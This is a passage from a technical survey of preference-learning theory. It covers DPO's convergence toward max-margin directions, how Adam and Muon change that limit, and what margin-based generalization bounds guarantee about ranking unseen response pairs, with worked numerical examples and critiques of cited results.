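The solution also depends on the shape of the loss. IPO's squared loss sets a target margin of ½ for every pair. Its best fit to the same three pairs is $w=(1/14,\,1/7)$, which points along $(1,2)$ and ranks $(-1,1)$ correctly. The easy pair $(3,3)$ still affects the fit because its margin of 0.64 is above the target, and the squared loss penalizes the excess.

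### From feature vectors to language models

The theorem applies exactly to an explicit reward model with a frozen representation, where the features are the representation differences $h^+-h^-$ and the weights are the linear head $u$. Razin and colleagues use this reduction in their theorem about responses made of unseen tokens. In practice, developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the features change along with the head.

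Under Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, $m_i\approx\langle\Phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$, DPO training is logistic regression with the gradient differences $\Phi_i$ as features and the weight change $\Delta\theta$ as coefficients. If some weight change gives every pair a positive margin, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the max-margin direction for these features.

For training in very small steps they also give the update at every time $T$, and not only in the limit:

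$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i(t))\,dt.$$

The coefficient $A_i$ is the total weight that pair $i$ has received during training. The margin of an unseen pair with features $\Phi$ is the inner product of this formula with $\Phi$, which equals $\sum_i A_i\langle\Phi_i,\Phi\rangle$. The model therefore ranks a new pair by its similarity to the training pairs, and the pairs that stayed difficult longest have the most weight.

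In the worked example, the three pairs have total weights of about 6.6, 1.9 and 0.1 by $t=1{,}000$. The unseen pair $(-1,1)$ has inner products of −1, 2 and 0 with them, so its margin is about $-6.6+3.9$, or −2.7. It was ranked correctly early on because each unit of weight on $(0,2)$ raises its margin by 2, while each unit on $(1,0)$ lowers it by only 1. The ranking became wrong once the weight on $(1,0)$ exceeded twice the weight on $(0,2)$.

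### How few pairs matter?

Sasaki and Sato argue that DPO's final direction depends on only a few support pairs. Part of their case is a bound. Let $\gamma_*$ be the largest attainable smallest margin for a unit vector, $s$ the number of support pairs, and $K$ the matrix of inner products between all $n$ feature vectors, with largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$. Along the max-margin direction, the support pairs' margins add up to $s\gamma_*$. This total cannot exceed the length of the sum of their features, which is at most $\sqrt{s\,\lambda_{\max}}$. Squaring and dividing by $s$ gives

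$$s \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\gamma_*^2}.$$

For 100 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, they report that this allows at most 14 support pairs in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and 11 in GPT-2 Medium (355 million).

The inequality is correct, but it can never rule out even one pair as a support pair. All $n$ pairs have a margin of at least $\gamma_*$, so applying the same argument to all of them gives $n\gamma_*^2\le\lambda_{\max}(K)$, and the right-hand side of the bound is always at least $n$. In the worked example, it is 25.8 for three pairs. The reported values of 14.6 and 11.3 for 100 pairs therefore cannot be values of this ratio. Replacing $\gamma_*$ with the smallest margin attained in the run, as Sasaki and Sato do, does not help, because the same argument applies to that margin. Such figures could arise if the trained network's margins differ from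 those of the linear approximation, but they are not evidence of few support pairs.

Their measurements of training weight are more informative. They summed each pair's weight over training and calculated the share of the total held by the 100 highest-weighted of 1,000 pairs, which would be 10% if all pairs counted equally. They trained the GPT-2 models on HH-RLHF and the larger models on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences labelled by GPT-4.

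| Model | After 1 epoch | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

Training weight clearly concentrates, and in the large models this happens within three epochs. This is consistent with approaching a max-margin solution, but any logistic loss produces some concentration, because pairs with large margins stop gaining weight while pairs that the model still misranks keep at least half the maximum weight at every step. A sharper test would be whether the most heavily weighted pairs all share the smallest normalised margin.

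Chosen and rejected responses often share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the gradients for shared tokens largely cancel. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of a typical DPO feature vector were near zero, compared with 4–20% when the same models learned to imitate chosen responses (supervised fine-tuning).

Sparse features may limit how far a learned preference generalizes. In GPT-2 Small, the most active 1% of parameters for "helpful" pairs and for "harmless" pairs overlapped by 19% under DPO and 55% under supervised fine-tuning. Sasaki and Sato also report that the inner product between the helpful update direction and the average harmless feature was 35 times smaller under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is less clean because DPO's features include the factor $\beta$, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would alone make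 the inner product ten times smaller.

Sasaki and Sato present low interference as an advantage for merging separately trained models, and GPT-2 Medium lost less performance when they merged its DPO updates. But by the formula for unseen margins, the same small inner products mean that training on helpfulness does little to improve or worsen the ranking of harmlessness pairs. Sasaki and Sato also note that the linear approximation may fail during the training of large models, and that the cancellation weakens or disappears when the two responses have little text in common.

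### Contradictory labels

If the same pair appears in the data in both orders, no weights can rank both copies correctly. Adding the pair $(-1,0)$ to the three in the worked example contradicts $(1,0)$. $w_1$ then settles at 0, while $w_2$ keeps growing because no pair opposes it. The direction turns towards $(0,1)$, which ranks the unseen pair $(-1,1)$ correctly. With eight labels for $(1,0)$ and two for $(-1,0)$, $w_1$ would settle at $\ln 4$, the finite optimum of the previous section, and the direction would still approach $(0,1)$. In the limit, one opposing label is enough to remove a contested feature from the direction, though with a thousand labels on the other side this would take an extremely long time.

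Separability is a mild assumption for DPO when all weights are trainable. A large language model has far more weights than there are preference pairs, so if the feature vectors are linearly independent, any labelling can be fitted by changing the weights. Separability is a stronger assumption for a linear head on a frozen representation. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have a representation of 4,096 numbers. A linear head on that representation can fit any labels on 4,096 pairs if their differences are linearly independent, but this is not guaranteed for 80,000 pairs.

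Real training runs can also end well before the model separates the data. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained models with DPO on conflicting preferences and tracked the reward margins of majority and minority pairs separately. The majority's margins rose during training, while the minority's stayed negative and kept falling. With enough training, a flexible enough model could learn the minority pairs one by one. They would then be among the hardest pairs in the data and would likely be support pairs.

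### Beyond linear models

The linearised account of DPO relies on an approximation that holds near the reference model, but the theorem describes the limit as the weights move infinitely far from that model. The max-margin direction for the initial features may still indicate the trend of training, but there is no reason to expect a real network to converge to it.

Lyu and Li avoid the approximation by studying the homogeneous networks for which they defined the normalised margin. Once the summed logistic loss falls below $\ln 2$, which requires the network to classify every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under training in infinitesimally small steps. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for maximising the margin. This is weaker than the linear result, because in a nonlinear network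 a direction can meet those conditions without having the largest possible margin.

The weight norm also grows slowly here, like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ for a network whose output scales with the $L$-th power of its weights. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin ended up several times larger.

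Transformers contain bias terms, normalisation layers and attention, which break exact homogeneity, and DPO's reward margin does not fit the definition either. The results for homogeneous models therefore do not strictly apply to DPO, though they do suggest that margin growth isn't peculiar to linear models.

### Adam and Muon favour other margins

The results so far concern gradient descent, which is rarely used to train language models. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, on a small separable dataset. After two million epochs, it had not reached the max-margin solution that gradient descent was approaching.

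When Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, it maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) rather than the Euclidean norm. Its updates then resemble steps of equal size in every coordinate. In the worked example, such steps would move $w$ along $(1,1)$ and leave the unseen pair $(-1,1)$ tied.

Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that Adam's bias depends on the batch size. With one example per step, the direction Adam approaches depends on the data, and they prove that for some datasets it is the same Euclidean max-margin direction that gradient descent approaches. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam ended up closer to that direction than to the $\ell_\infty$ max-margin direction. Typical preference training uses batches of dozens or hundreds of pairs, so it falls between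 the single-example and full-batch cases.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, replaces the gradient with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but equal singular values. In its idealised form, it maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights (the spectral norm). For a single training example with the feature matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, gradient descent from zero moves along $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, while idealised Muon moves along the identity matrix.

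Implementations divide the gradient by its norm plus a small constant ($10^{-7}$ by default), then approximate this operation with a fixed number of polynomial steps. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that this version has the same limit as gradient descent. Once the gradient's norm is much smaller than the constant, the divisor is nearly fixed, and the update is proportional to the gradient again. Baek and colleagues note that Adam's stability constant eventually has a similar effect.

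Neither result is very informative about a preference run of ordinary length. A logistic weight falls to $10^{-7}$ only at a reward margin of about 16, so unless the features are tiny, training ends before the constants dominate. During the run, the optimizer's distinctive geometry probably matters more than the limit it would reach later.

### What short runs learn first

Most preference training lasts one to three epochs. The convergence rates in Ji and Telgarsky (2019), *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, give a rough idea of how far from the limit it stops. For gradient descent with a constant step size on the exponential loss, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the error in the direction shrinks like $\ln n/\ln t$ for $n$ examples and $t$ steps, and that no better general rate is possible. Three epochs over 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 take about 1,400 steps, which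 makes the ratio 1.5. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 would take about $10^{48}$ steps. Ji and Telgarsky also show that the error can shrink like $\ln n/t$ if the step size increases aggressively as the loss falls. Adam rescales its steps, so it may approach its own limit faster than the logarithmic rate suggests.

The direction is determined differently early in training. DPO weights all pairs equally at the start, so the first update is proportional to the sum of their feature vectors. In the worked example this sum is $(4,5)$, and the easy pair contributes $(3,3)$ of it. The easy pair has the most influence at the start because its feature vector is the longest, but it has no influence in the limit.

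Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, observed this effect in a language model. They used DPO to train the output layer of Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a persona, such as an agreeable one, and "No" to statements that do not. The earlier layers were fixed, so this is close to the linear setting. The loss fell faster for personas when the representations of the two groups of statements were further apart. The decision boundary at first turned towards the difference between the two groups' average representations, which need not be the max-margin direction.

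When they trained two behaviours together, the first update was proportional to the average of their mean differences. A behaviour with a large difference therefore has more influence on the direction of the shared update, and the update helps less with a behaviour whose difference is small or points in another direction. In their experiments, the loss fell faster for the behaviour that this calculation favoured, and the gap between the two loss curves was wider when the calculated advantage was larger.

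Explicit reward models have the same bias, which Xie and colleagues corrected for by dividing by representation distance. Among the benchmark pairs that only one of the corrected and uncorrected models ranked correctly, the corrected model had its clearest advantage on pairs with close representations, as the theory predicts. On RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% on hard pairs and fell from 84.6% to 83.8% on easy ones. The corrected model was also better at picking the best of up to 402 candidate responses, as judged by a larger reward model.

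In the worked example, this correction changes the first update from $(4,5)$ to $(1,1)$, which is closer to the limiting direction $(2,1)$. With fixed representations, the correction only multiplies each pair's loss by a constant, so it cannot change the limit, and a reward model that had already reached its max-margin direction would gain nothing from it. The gain Xie and colleagues found on reasoning pairs therefore suggests that their uncorrected models were still far from that direction when training stopped, though the inference is loose because they also trained the representations.

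## What margin bounds guarantee about ranking unseen pairs

Plain gradient descent slowly turns towards weights with a large normalised margin. Margin bounds are the main theoretical reason to expect this to help. They put an upper limit on the share of new pairs that a model ranks wrongly, based on its margins on the training pairs, the size of its weights and features, and the number of training pairs.

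### The bound for a linear scorer

In an explicit reward model with a fixed representation, each training pair gives a difference vector $x_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, and the linear head $u$ assigns the pair a reward margin of $\langle u, x_i\rangle$. This is score-based ranking, and Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* lists margin bounds among the advantages of that approach.

Suppose that no difference vector is longer than $r$ (a length here, not a reward) and that the head is no longer than $L$. Draw $n$ pairs independently from some distribution, having fixed a threshold $\rho>0$ beforehand. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such head satisfies

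$$P\big(\langle u,x\rangle\le 0\big)\;\le\;\frac{\#\{i:\langle u,x_i\rangle<\rho\}}{n}+\frac{2rL}{\rho\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left-hand side is the error rate on new pairs from the same distribution. The first term on the right is the share of training pairs with a margin below $\rho$, including pairs the model ranks correctly but narrowly. The second term grows with the heads' capacity to fit the sample by chance. The last term allows for an unlucky draw of the training set.

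With $r=L=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the second term is $2/(0.1\times100)=0.20$, and at 95% confidence the last term is about 0.01. If every training pair meets the threshold, the model misranks at most about 21% of new pairs. At $\rho=0.02$ the second term alone reaches 1, so the bound gives no information.

A higher threshold shrinks the second term but leaves more pairs below it. For one trained head, the trade-off might look like this (the shares in the second column are invented):

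| Threshold $\rho$ | Share of training pairs below it | Second term | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The bound requires $\rho$ to be fixed before seeing the data, so it doesn't directly apply if we pick the best row afterward. Allowing that choice adds only a small term to the bound. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020) shows that, for a similar bound, this term grows only like $\log\log(1/\rho)$.

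The bound depends on how far apart the model can keep chosen and rejected responses for a given length of $u$, not on the number of features. A head with thousands of weights may be able to fit arbitrary labels, but usually only with tiny normalised margins, which make the bound useless.

### Where the terms come from

The proof replaces the error count with a continuous function, the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\rho$, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The ramp loss lies between the step function that counts margins below 0 and the one that counts margins below $\rho$, so we only need to show that no head has a much higher average ramp loss on new pairs than on the training pairs.

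Swapping one training pair for another changes the largest value of this gap over all heads by at most $1/n$. A standard concentration inequality then implies that this largest gap exceeds its expected value by more than the last term with probability at most $\delta$.

To bound the expected value, one attaches a random sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ to each training pair and asks how strongly the losses of the best-suited head can correlate with these coin flips. This is the Rademacher complexity, for which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds. The expected gap is at most twice the complexity. Since the ramp's slope is never steeper than $1/\rho$, the losses can correlate with the signs at most $1/\rho$ times as strongly as the margins do. For the margins themselves,

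$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|u\|\le L}\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i\langle u,x_i\rangle=\frac Ln\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Ln\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{rL}{\sqrt n}.$$

The equality holds because the best head points along the signed sum. The first inequality holds because the products of different pairs cancel on average under random signs. Multiplying by 2 and by $1/\rho$ gives the second term of the bound.

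This guarantee is loose. Shrinking the 0.20 in the example to 0.01 would take 4 million pairs. Testing on 1,000 held-out pairs gives a much tighter guarantee, because the true error rate exceeds the held-out rate by more than 0.04 in fewer than 5% of such tests. Held-out pairs are therefore a better way to measure how well a reward model ranks. The bound is more useful as a guide to which properties of training ought to matter.

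Cortes and colleagues prove a sharper version, in which the excess over the first term shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ when every training pair clears the threshold. At the sample sizes used in preference training, however, its larger constants outweigh the faster rate. With the example's numbers, their explicit formula for linear scorers gives about 300, while the simple bound gives 0.21.

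### Larger margins from larger weights

Suppose training doubles the length of the head $u$ without changing its direction. Every reward margin doubles, so the same share of pairs clears a threshold of $2\rho$ as cleared $\rho$ before. But the limit $L$ must also double to admit the longer head, so the term $2rL/(\rho\sqrt n)$ doesn't change when $2\rho$ replaces $\rho$. The bound therefore depends on $\rho$ and $L$ only through the normalised margin $\rho/L$.

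A rise in reward margins, which most preference-training software plots by default, is therefore not in itself evidence of better generalization. In the earlier worked example with three training pairs, the smallest margin doubled from 6.90 to 13.82 between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The same margin divided by the length of the weight vector rose only from 0.857 to 0.876, and its highest possible value is 0.894.

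The same holds for DPO under Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, with the weight change $\Delta\theta$ in place of $u$. For a given weight change, doubling $\beta$ also doubles the plotted margins but does not change the bound, because it scales the features by the same factor. A plot of margins divided by the distance from the reference model would be more informative, although it too would be of little use once the linear approximation fails.

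### Pairs that share a prompt

The proof assumes that pairs are independent, but in preference datasets they often aren't. If annotators rank four responses to a prompt, developers can extract six pairs that all share that prompt, and some of these pairs carry no new information. For example, the difference vector for A over C is the sum of those for A over B and B over C. So if the model gives A over B and B over C margins above $\rho$, A over C must have a margin above $2\rho$, and including it improves the first term of the bound without testing the model any further.

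The theorem still holds if $n$ is the number of prompts rather than pairs. Choosing one pair at random from each prompt gives an independent sample, and averaging the argument over all such choices gives the same bound. With 10,000 pairs, six per prompt, $n$ falls to 1,667 and the second term at $\rho=0.1$ rises from 0.20 to 0.49.

Reusing a response in many pairs has a similar effect if future pairs will contain other responses. Shared prompts also distort held-out accuracy. A random split by pair puts comparisons from the same prompt in both the training and held-out sets, so the result measures accuracy on new pairs from familiar prompts and probably overstates accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

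### The smallest margin or all of them

The max-margin direction depends on the pairs with the smallest margin, but the bound depends on how many pairs have margins above a threshold. This difference was central to a dispute about boosting that began in the late 1990s.

AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers, usually small decision trees, by a weighted vote. The margin of an example is the total weight of the correct votes minus that of the wrong ones, where the weights sum to 1. AdaBoost's test error often keeps falling after its training error has reached zero. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues attributed this to the margins continuing to grow. They proved that the error rate on new examples is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\theta$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln|H|\ln n/(\theta^2n)}$, where $|H|$ is the number of available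 weak classifiers and $n$ is the number of training examples.

A year later Breiman objected. He proved a tighter bound that used only the smallest margin, which suggested that the smallest margin was the one that mattered. He also built an algorithm, arc-gv, that maximises it. Arc-gv produced larger smallest margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was typically worse.

Reyzin and Schapire found a flaw in the experiment in 2006. Breiman had kept the number of leaves per tree constant, but arc-gv's trees were deeper and hence more complex. When they limited both algorithms to trees with two leaves, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but its other margins were poor. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, then answered the theoretical half of the objection with a bound of the form

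$$p_\theta+O\left(\frac{\ln|H|\ln n}{\theta^2n}+\sqrt{p_\theta\,\frac{\ln|H|\ln n}{\theta^2n}}\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the share of training examples with a margin below $\theta$. With $\theta$ at the smallest margin, $p_\theta$ is zero and the bound has the same order as Breiman's. A higher $\theta$ can give a better result at the cost of a few examples below it. There is little room for improvement, because Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, constructed problems on which the error matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

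Larger margins do not reliably reduce test error. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, kept AdaBoost's trees and recomputed only their voting weights, so that no training margin shrank and the smallest increase was as large as possible. On one credit-approval dataset, every margin rose by at least 0.03, but test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. Across 20 datasets and four ensemble sizes, with four-leaf trees, the new weights did better than AdaBoost's in 12 cases, worse in 10, and tied in the rest. These results undermine the inference that improving the bound improves the model, but they do not contradict the bounds themselves, which often exceed 1 in practice and so permit almost any outcome.

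For preference training, the dispute is a reason for caution about the max-margin limit. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 pairs have a normalised margin above 0.2 and the other 100, perhaps mislabelled, have one below 0.01. With $r=1$ and a threshold of 0.2, the bound for linear scorers is $0.01+0.10+0.01=0.12$. Setting the threshold at the smallest margin makes the bound useless. If further training raised the 100 small margins by turning the weight vector away from the other 9,900 pairs, the 0.12 bound could get worse.

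The three-pair example shows the tradeoff between the smallest margin and the others. The max-margin direction $(1,0.5)$ gives the training pairs normalised margins of 0.89, 0.89 and 4.02. The direction $(1,1)$ has a smaller minimum, 0.71, but larger margins on the other two pairs, 1.41 and 4.24. We can't tell from either kind of bound which direction ranks new pairs better, because that depends on what those pairs are.

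### Doubts about deep networks

Once the representation changes during training, the linear bound no longer applies. Similar bounds exist for deep networks, but they depend on how much each layer can stretch its input. One bound from Cortes and colleagues contains the largest stretch per layer, raised to the power of twice the number of layers. For 32 layers that can each double the length of their input, this factor is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, which is too large for any dataset to offset.

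Calculating such bounds more carefully may not be enough. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argue that uniform convergence, the strategy behind these bounds, can itself fail. One of their examples needs only a linear classifier. Each input has a small component that reveals its label and thousands of components of pure noise. Gradient descent learns the signal but also stores the noise of the training examples in the classifier's weights. The noise in fresh examples is nearly perpendicular to the stored noise, so the stored noise barely affects predictions and test error is low.

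Reversing the noise in every training example produces a dataset exactly as probable as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover the gap between training and test error for all classifiers and nearly all datasets at once, including this classifier and dataset, so it must allow for a gap close to 1. The argument still works when the bound covers only classifiers that gradient descent finds. In experiments with real networks, Nagarajan and Kolter also found that several published bounds grew as the training set grew, while test error fell.

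In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, published the same year, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers with different settings and tested how well about 40 measures predicted which ones would generalize. Several measures built from weight norms did badly, and some tended to predict the opposite of what happened. Better predictions came from measures of how much the weights can be disturbed before training performance suffers. Margins can still be useful for diagnosis. In an earlier study, Jiang and other colleagues predicted the gap between training and test accuracy quite well from normalised margins at several layers of a network. Their method fits a formula to many trained networks and offers no guarantee for any one of them.

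Fine-tuned language models differ from image classifiers trained from scratch, and a small weight change near a good starting point may be easier to bound. But preference training still faces the problems of having many layers and storing noise.

### A guarantee for short training runs

Results written for preference training try to get further by assuming more about the data. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study the early phase of a run, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their theory each response is a single token, and training changes only the output layer, which acts on a fixed embedding $g(x)$ of the prompt. Under training in very small steps, the reward margin $m_j$ of a pair changes at the rate

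$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-m_i)\,s_{ij}\,\langle g(x_i),g(x_j)\rangle,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and the sum runs over the training pairs. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 2 if pairs $i$ and $j$ have the same chosen and the same rejected token, −2 if the two tokens have swapped roles, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. The formula holds for unseen pairs as well. It is a special case of the similarity rule that Sasaki and Sato use, with the similarity split into two parts: a training pair pushes up the margin of a new pair when their prompts have similar embeddings and their preferences agree.

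To turn this into a guarantee, Im and Li assume the data consist of $K$ concepts, such as personality traits. Each concept $k$ has two clusters of prompts, centred at $b+c_k$ and $b-c_k$, with one fixed preference per cluster. The vector $b$ is common to all prompts, and the $c_k$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $b$ and to one another. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $v$ scatters the prompts around their centres, and the training set has $Q$ examples per cluster.

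If the noise and the overlap between concepts are small enough, then with high probability every training pair has a reward margin between 0.027 and 1.10 by the time

$$t=\frac{n\,\tau\ln3}{10\,Q\beta^2}=\frac{K\tau\ln3}{5\beta^2}.$$

The second form follows from $n=2KQ$. So the time needed grows with the number of concepts. Im and Li also write that more examples per concept shorten it, but $Q$ cancels out of their formula. A new prompt from one of the clusters has nearly the same inner products with the training set as its neighbours do, so its margin follows theirs. The second theorem makes this precise: at that time, the error rate on new pairs is at most

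$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

This tends to zero as $Q$ grows, but very slowly. Even for one concept, it drops below 1 only when $Q$ passes about 5.6 billion. Im and Li give a tighter version in their appendix and present this one for clarity.

The conditions are also demanding. The theorems require $d\le5Q$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension, and $v\le1/(4\sqrt Q)$. Llama-2-7B's embeddings have $d=4{,}096$, so $Q$ must be at least 820 and $v$ at most 0.0087. Each cluster centre then lies more than 100 standard deviations from the midpoint between the two clusters, so almost any sensible method would separate them.

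Another condition limits the common vector $b$ to a length of at most ½, which keeps the cosine similarity between prompts from different concepts below about 0.2. Im and Li found that the embeddings of different personas in Llama-2-7B have a high average similarity, but are nearly perpendicular after the common part is subtracted. This supports the general structure they assume for the data, as they argue, but the high similarity suggests that $b$ is longer than the theorems allow.

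Im and Li's main experiment tests the predicted speed of margin growth, not the error bound. They fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama-2 model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. As the theory predicts, reward margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and held-out pairs. The formula for margin growth therefore seems to describe some of the real behavior even when its assumptions don't hold. For responses of several tokens, they derive a similar formula with extra terms for the token probabilities, but prove no guarantee.

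### Random errors in the labels

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) extends the approach to wrong labels, which are common. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. In one of their two noise models, an annotator flips each label with probability $\epsilon$. In the other, labels are more random the closer the two responses are in true reward. The results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC because early in training all three losses push every pair in much the same way.

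The embeddings now lie on a sphere, in two clouds around different mean directions, and a number $k$ measures how tightly each cloud concentrates. Provided that the directions are far enough apart and the run is short, the error rate on clean new pairs is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d\,k^2}{5(2+k)}\right)\quad\text{as long as}\quad \epsilon\le\frac12-O\left(\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right).$$

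The noise rate does not appear in the exponential, so wrong labels do not weaken the guarantee until their share reaches a threshold near one half. This is because flipped pairs pull the weights in the opposite direction and mostly cancel against correct ones. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the average pull in the right direction is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, while the random error in that average still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The weights keep the right direction if the average pull is clearly larger than the random error, which takes a number of pairs proportional to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. Going from 25% wrong labels to 45% multiplies the number of pairs needed by 25.

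Concentration strongly affects the exponential, which in 512 dimensions is about $10^{-15}$ for $k=1$ but 0.47 for $k=1/8$. Im and Li tested this with simulated data and then with Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's persona datasets. In the model's embeddings, the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". As the noise rate increased, accuracy on the first dataset held up longer, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which separated both behaviours more widely, was more robust on both, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was less robust.

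This robustness holds only for short training runs. In the max-margin limit, a single flipped pair can change the direction of the solution, so stopping early protects against bad labels as well as large margins. The theorem also assumes that labeling errors are random. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, the errors are systematic, and more data will make the model learn that bias more accurately.

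### Network size, intransitive preferences and sample size

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give up the clusters and ask what limits DPO in general. They measure the excess loss, meaning the amount by which a model's expected DPO loss exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor of pairwise choices could reach. For a network that minimises the training loss, they bound it by a sum of separate parts:

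$$\underbrace{C\,(\ell w)^{-4a/d}}_{\text{network size}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal I}_{\text{intransitivity}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{sample size}}.$$

Here $\ell$ and $w$ are the network's depth and width, $a$ (at most 1) is the smoothness of the ideal reward function, and $d$ is the input dimension. $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the rewards the network can represent. In the theory, these rewards are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, so the largest possible loss on a pair is $M=\ln(1+e^{2B})$.

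The middle term is new. A model that gives each response a single reward can represent only preferences whose log-odds add up to zero around every triangle (A against B, B against C, and C against A). $\mathcal I$ is the average squared value of this sum over random triangles. Suppose three responses are equally common, and people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Every log-odds is then 0.85, and the triangle adds up to 2.54. The best any reward function can do is rate all three equal, which gives an excess loss of 0.055. The middle term is 0.060, so the bound is close to the true value here. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\mathcal I$ for preferences that are never nearly certain, so a larger network or more data cannot remove this loss.

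Preferences can be transitive and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.84. If the true probability is 0.75, no reward function can match all three probabilities, so some loss remains, although a reward function can still rank all three responses correctly.

By a further inequality, the model's accuracy when ranking by reward falls short of the best achievable accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}$. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a shortfall below 10 percentage points requires an excess loss below 0.005. The inequality also carries the middle term into the accuracy bound in cases like the last one, where intransitivity does not reduce accuracy.

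In practice the other terms dominate, so the theorem is more useful for distinguishing the sources of error than for measuring them. With rewards clipped at ±2, 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.11, which allows a shortfall of 47 percentage points. The network-size term vanishes in the limit, but for an input of 4,096 dimensions, doubling the depth or the width reduces it by less than a tenth of a percent.

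It also assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution. This holds for pairs sampled from a single model, but not for datasets like those of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose chosen and rejected responses come from different models.

### Ranking, and not what the model writes

All the bounds so far concern how well the reward ranks new pairs drawn from the training distribution. If the subject or wording changes, the bounds no longer apply, and accuracy depends on how the training comparisons connect to the test comparisons.

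Guarantees about a model's own output require different theorems. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap in average true reward between a trained policy's responses and those of the best possible policy. Apart from a term due to the KL penalty, the gap shrinks like $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and like $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of features in the reward function and the policy. These bounds hold when the reward is linear in known features, the policy's log-probabilities are also linear (apart from the normalising term), and the optimizer finds the exact minimum. They also depend on how well the training pairs cover the feature space, which cannot be determined from margins.

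A margin bound also does not determine the probability of any response. Policies 1 and 2 in the earlier toy example have the same reward margin, so the response pair counts equally towards any of these bounds under both, but the chosen response becomes more probable only under Policy 1. Wills and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can move the ratio of two responses' probabilities in the preferred direction while both responses become less probable.

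## Why the chosen and rejected responses can both lose probability

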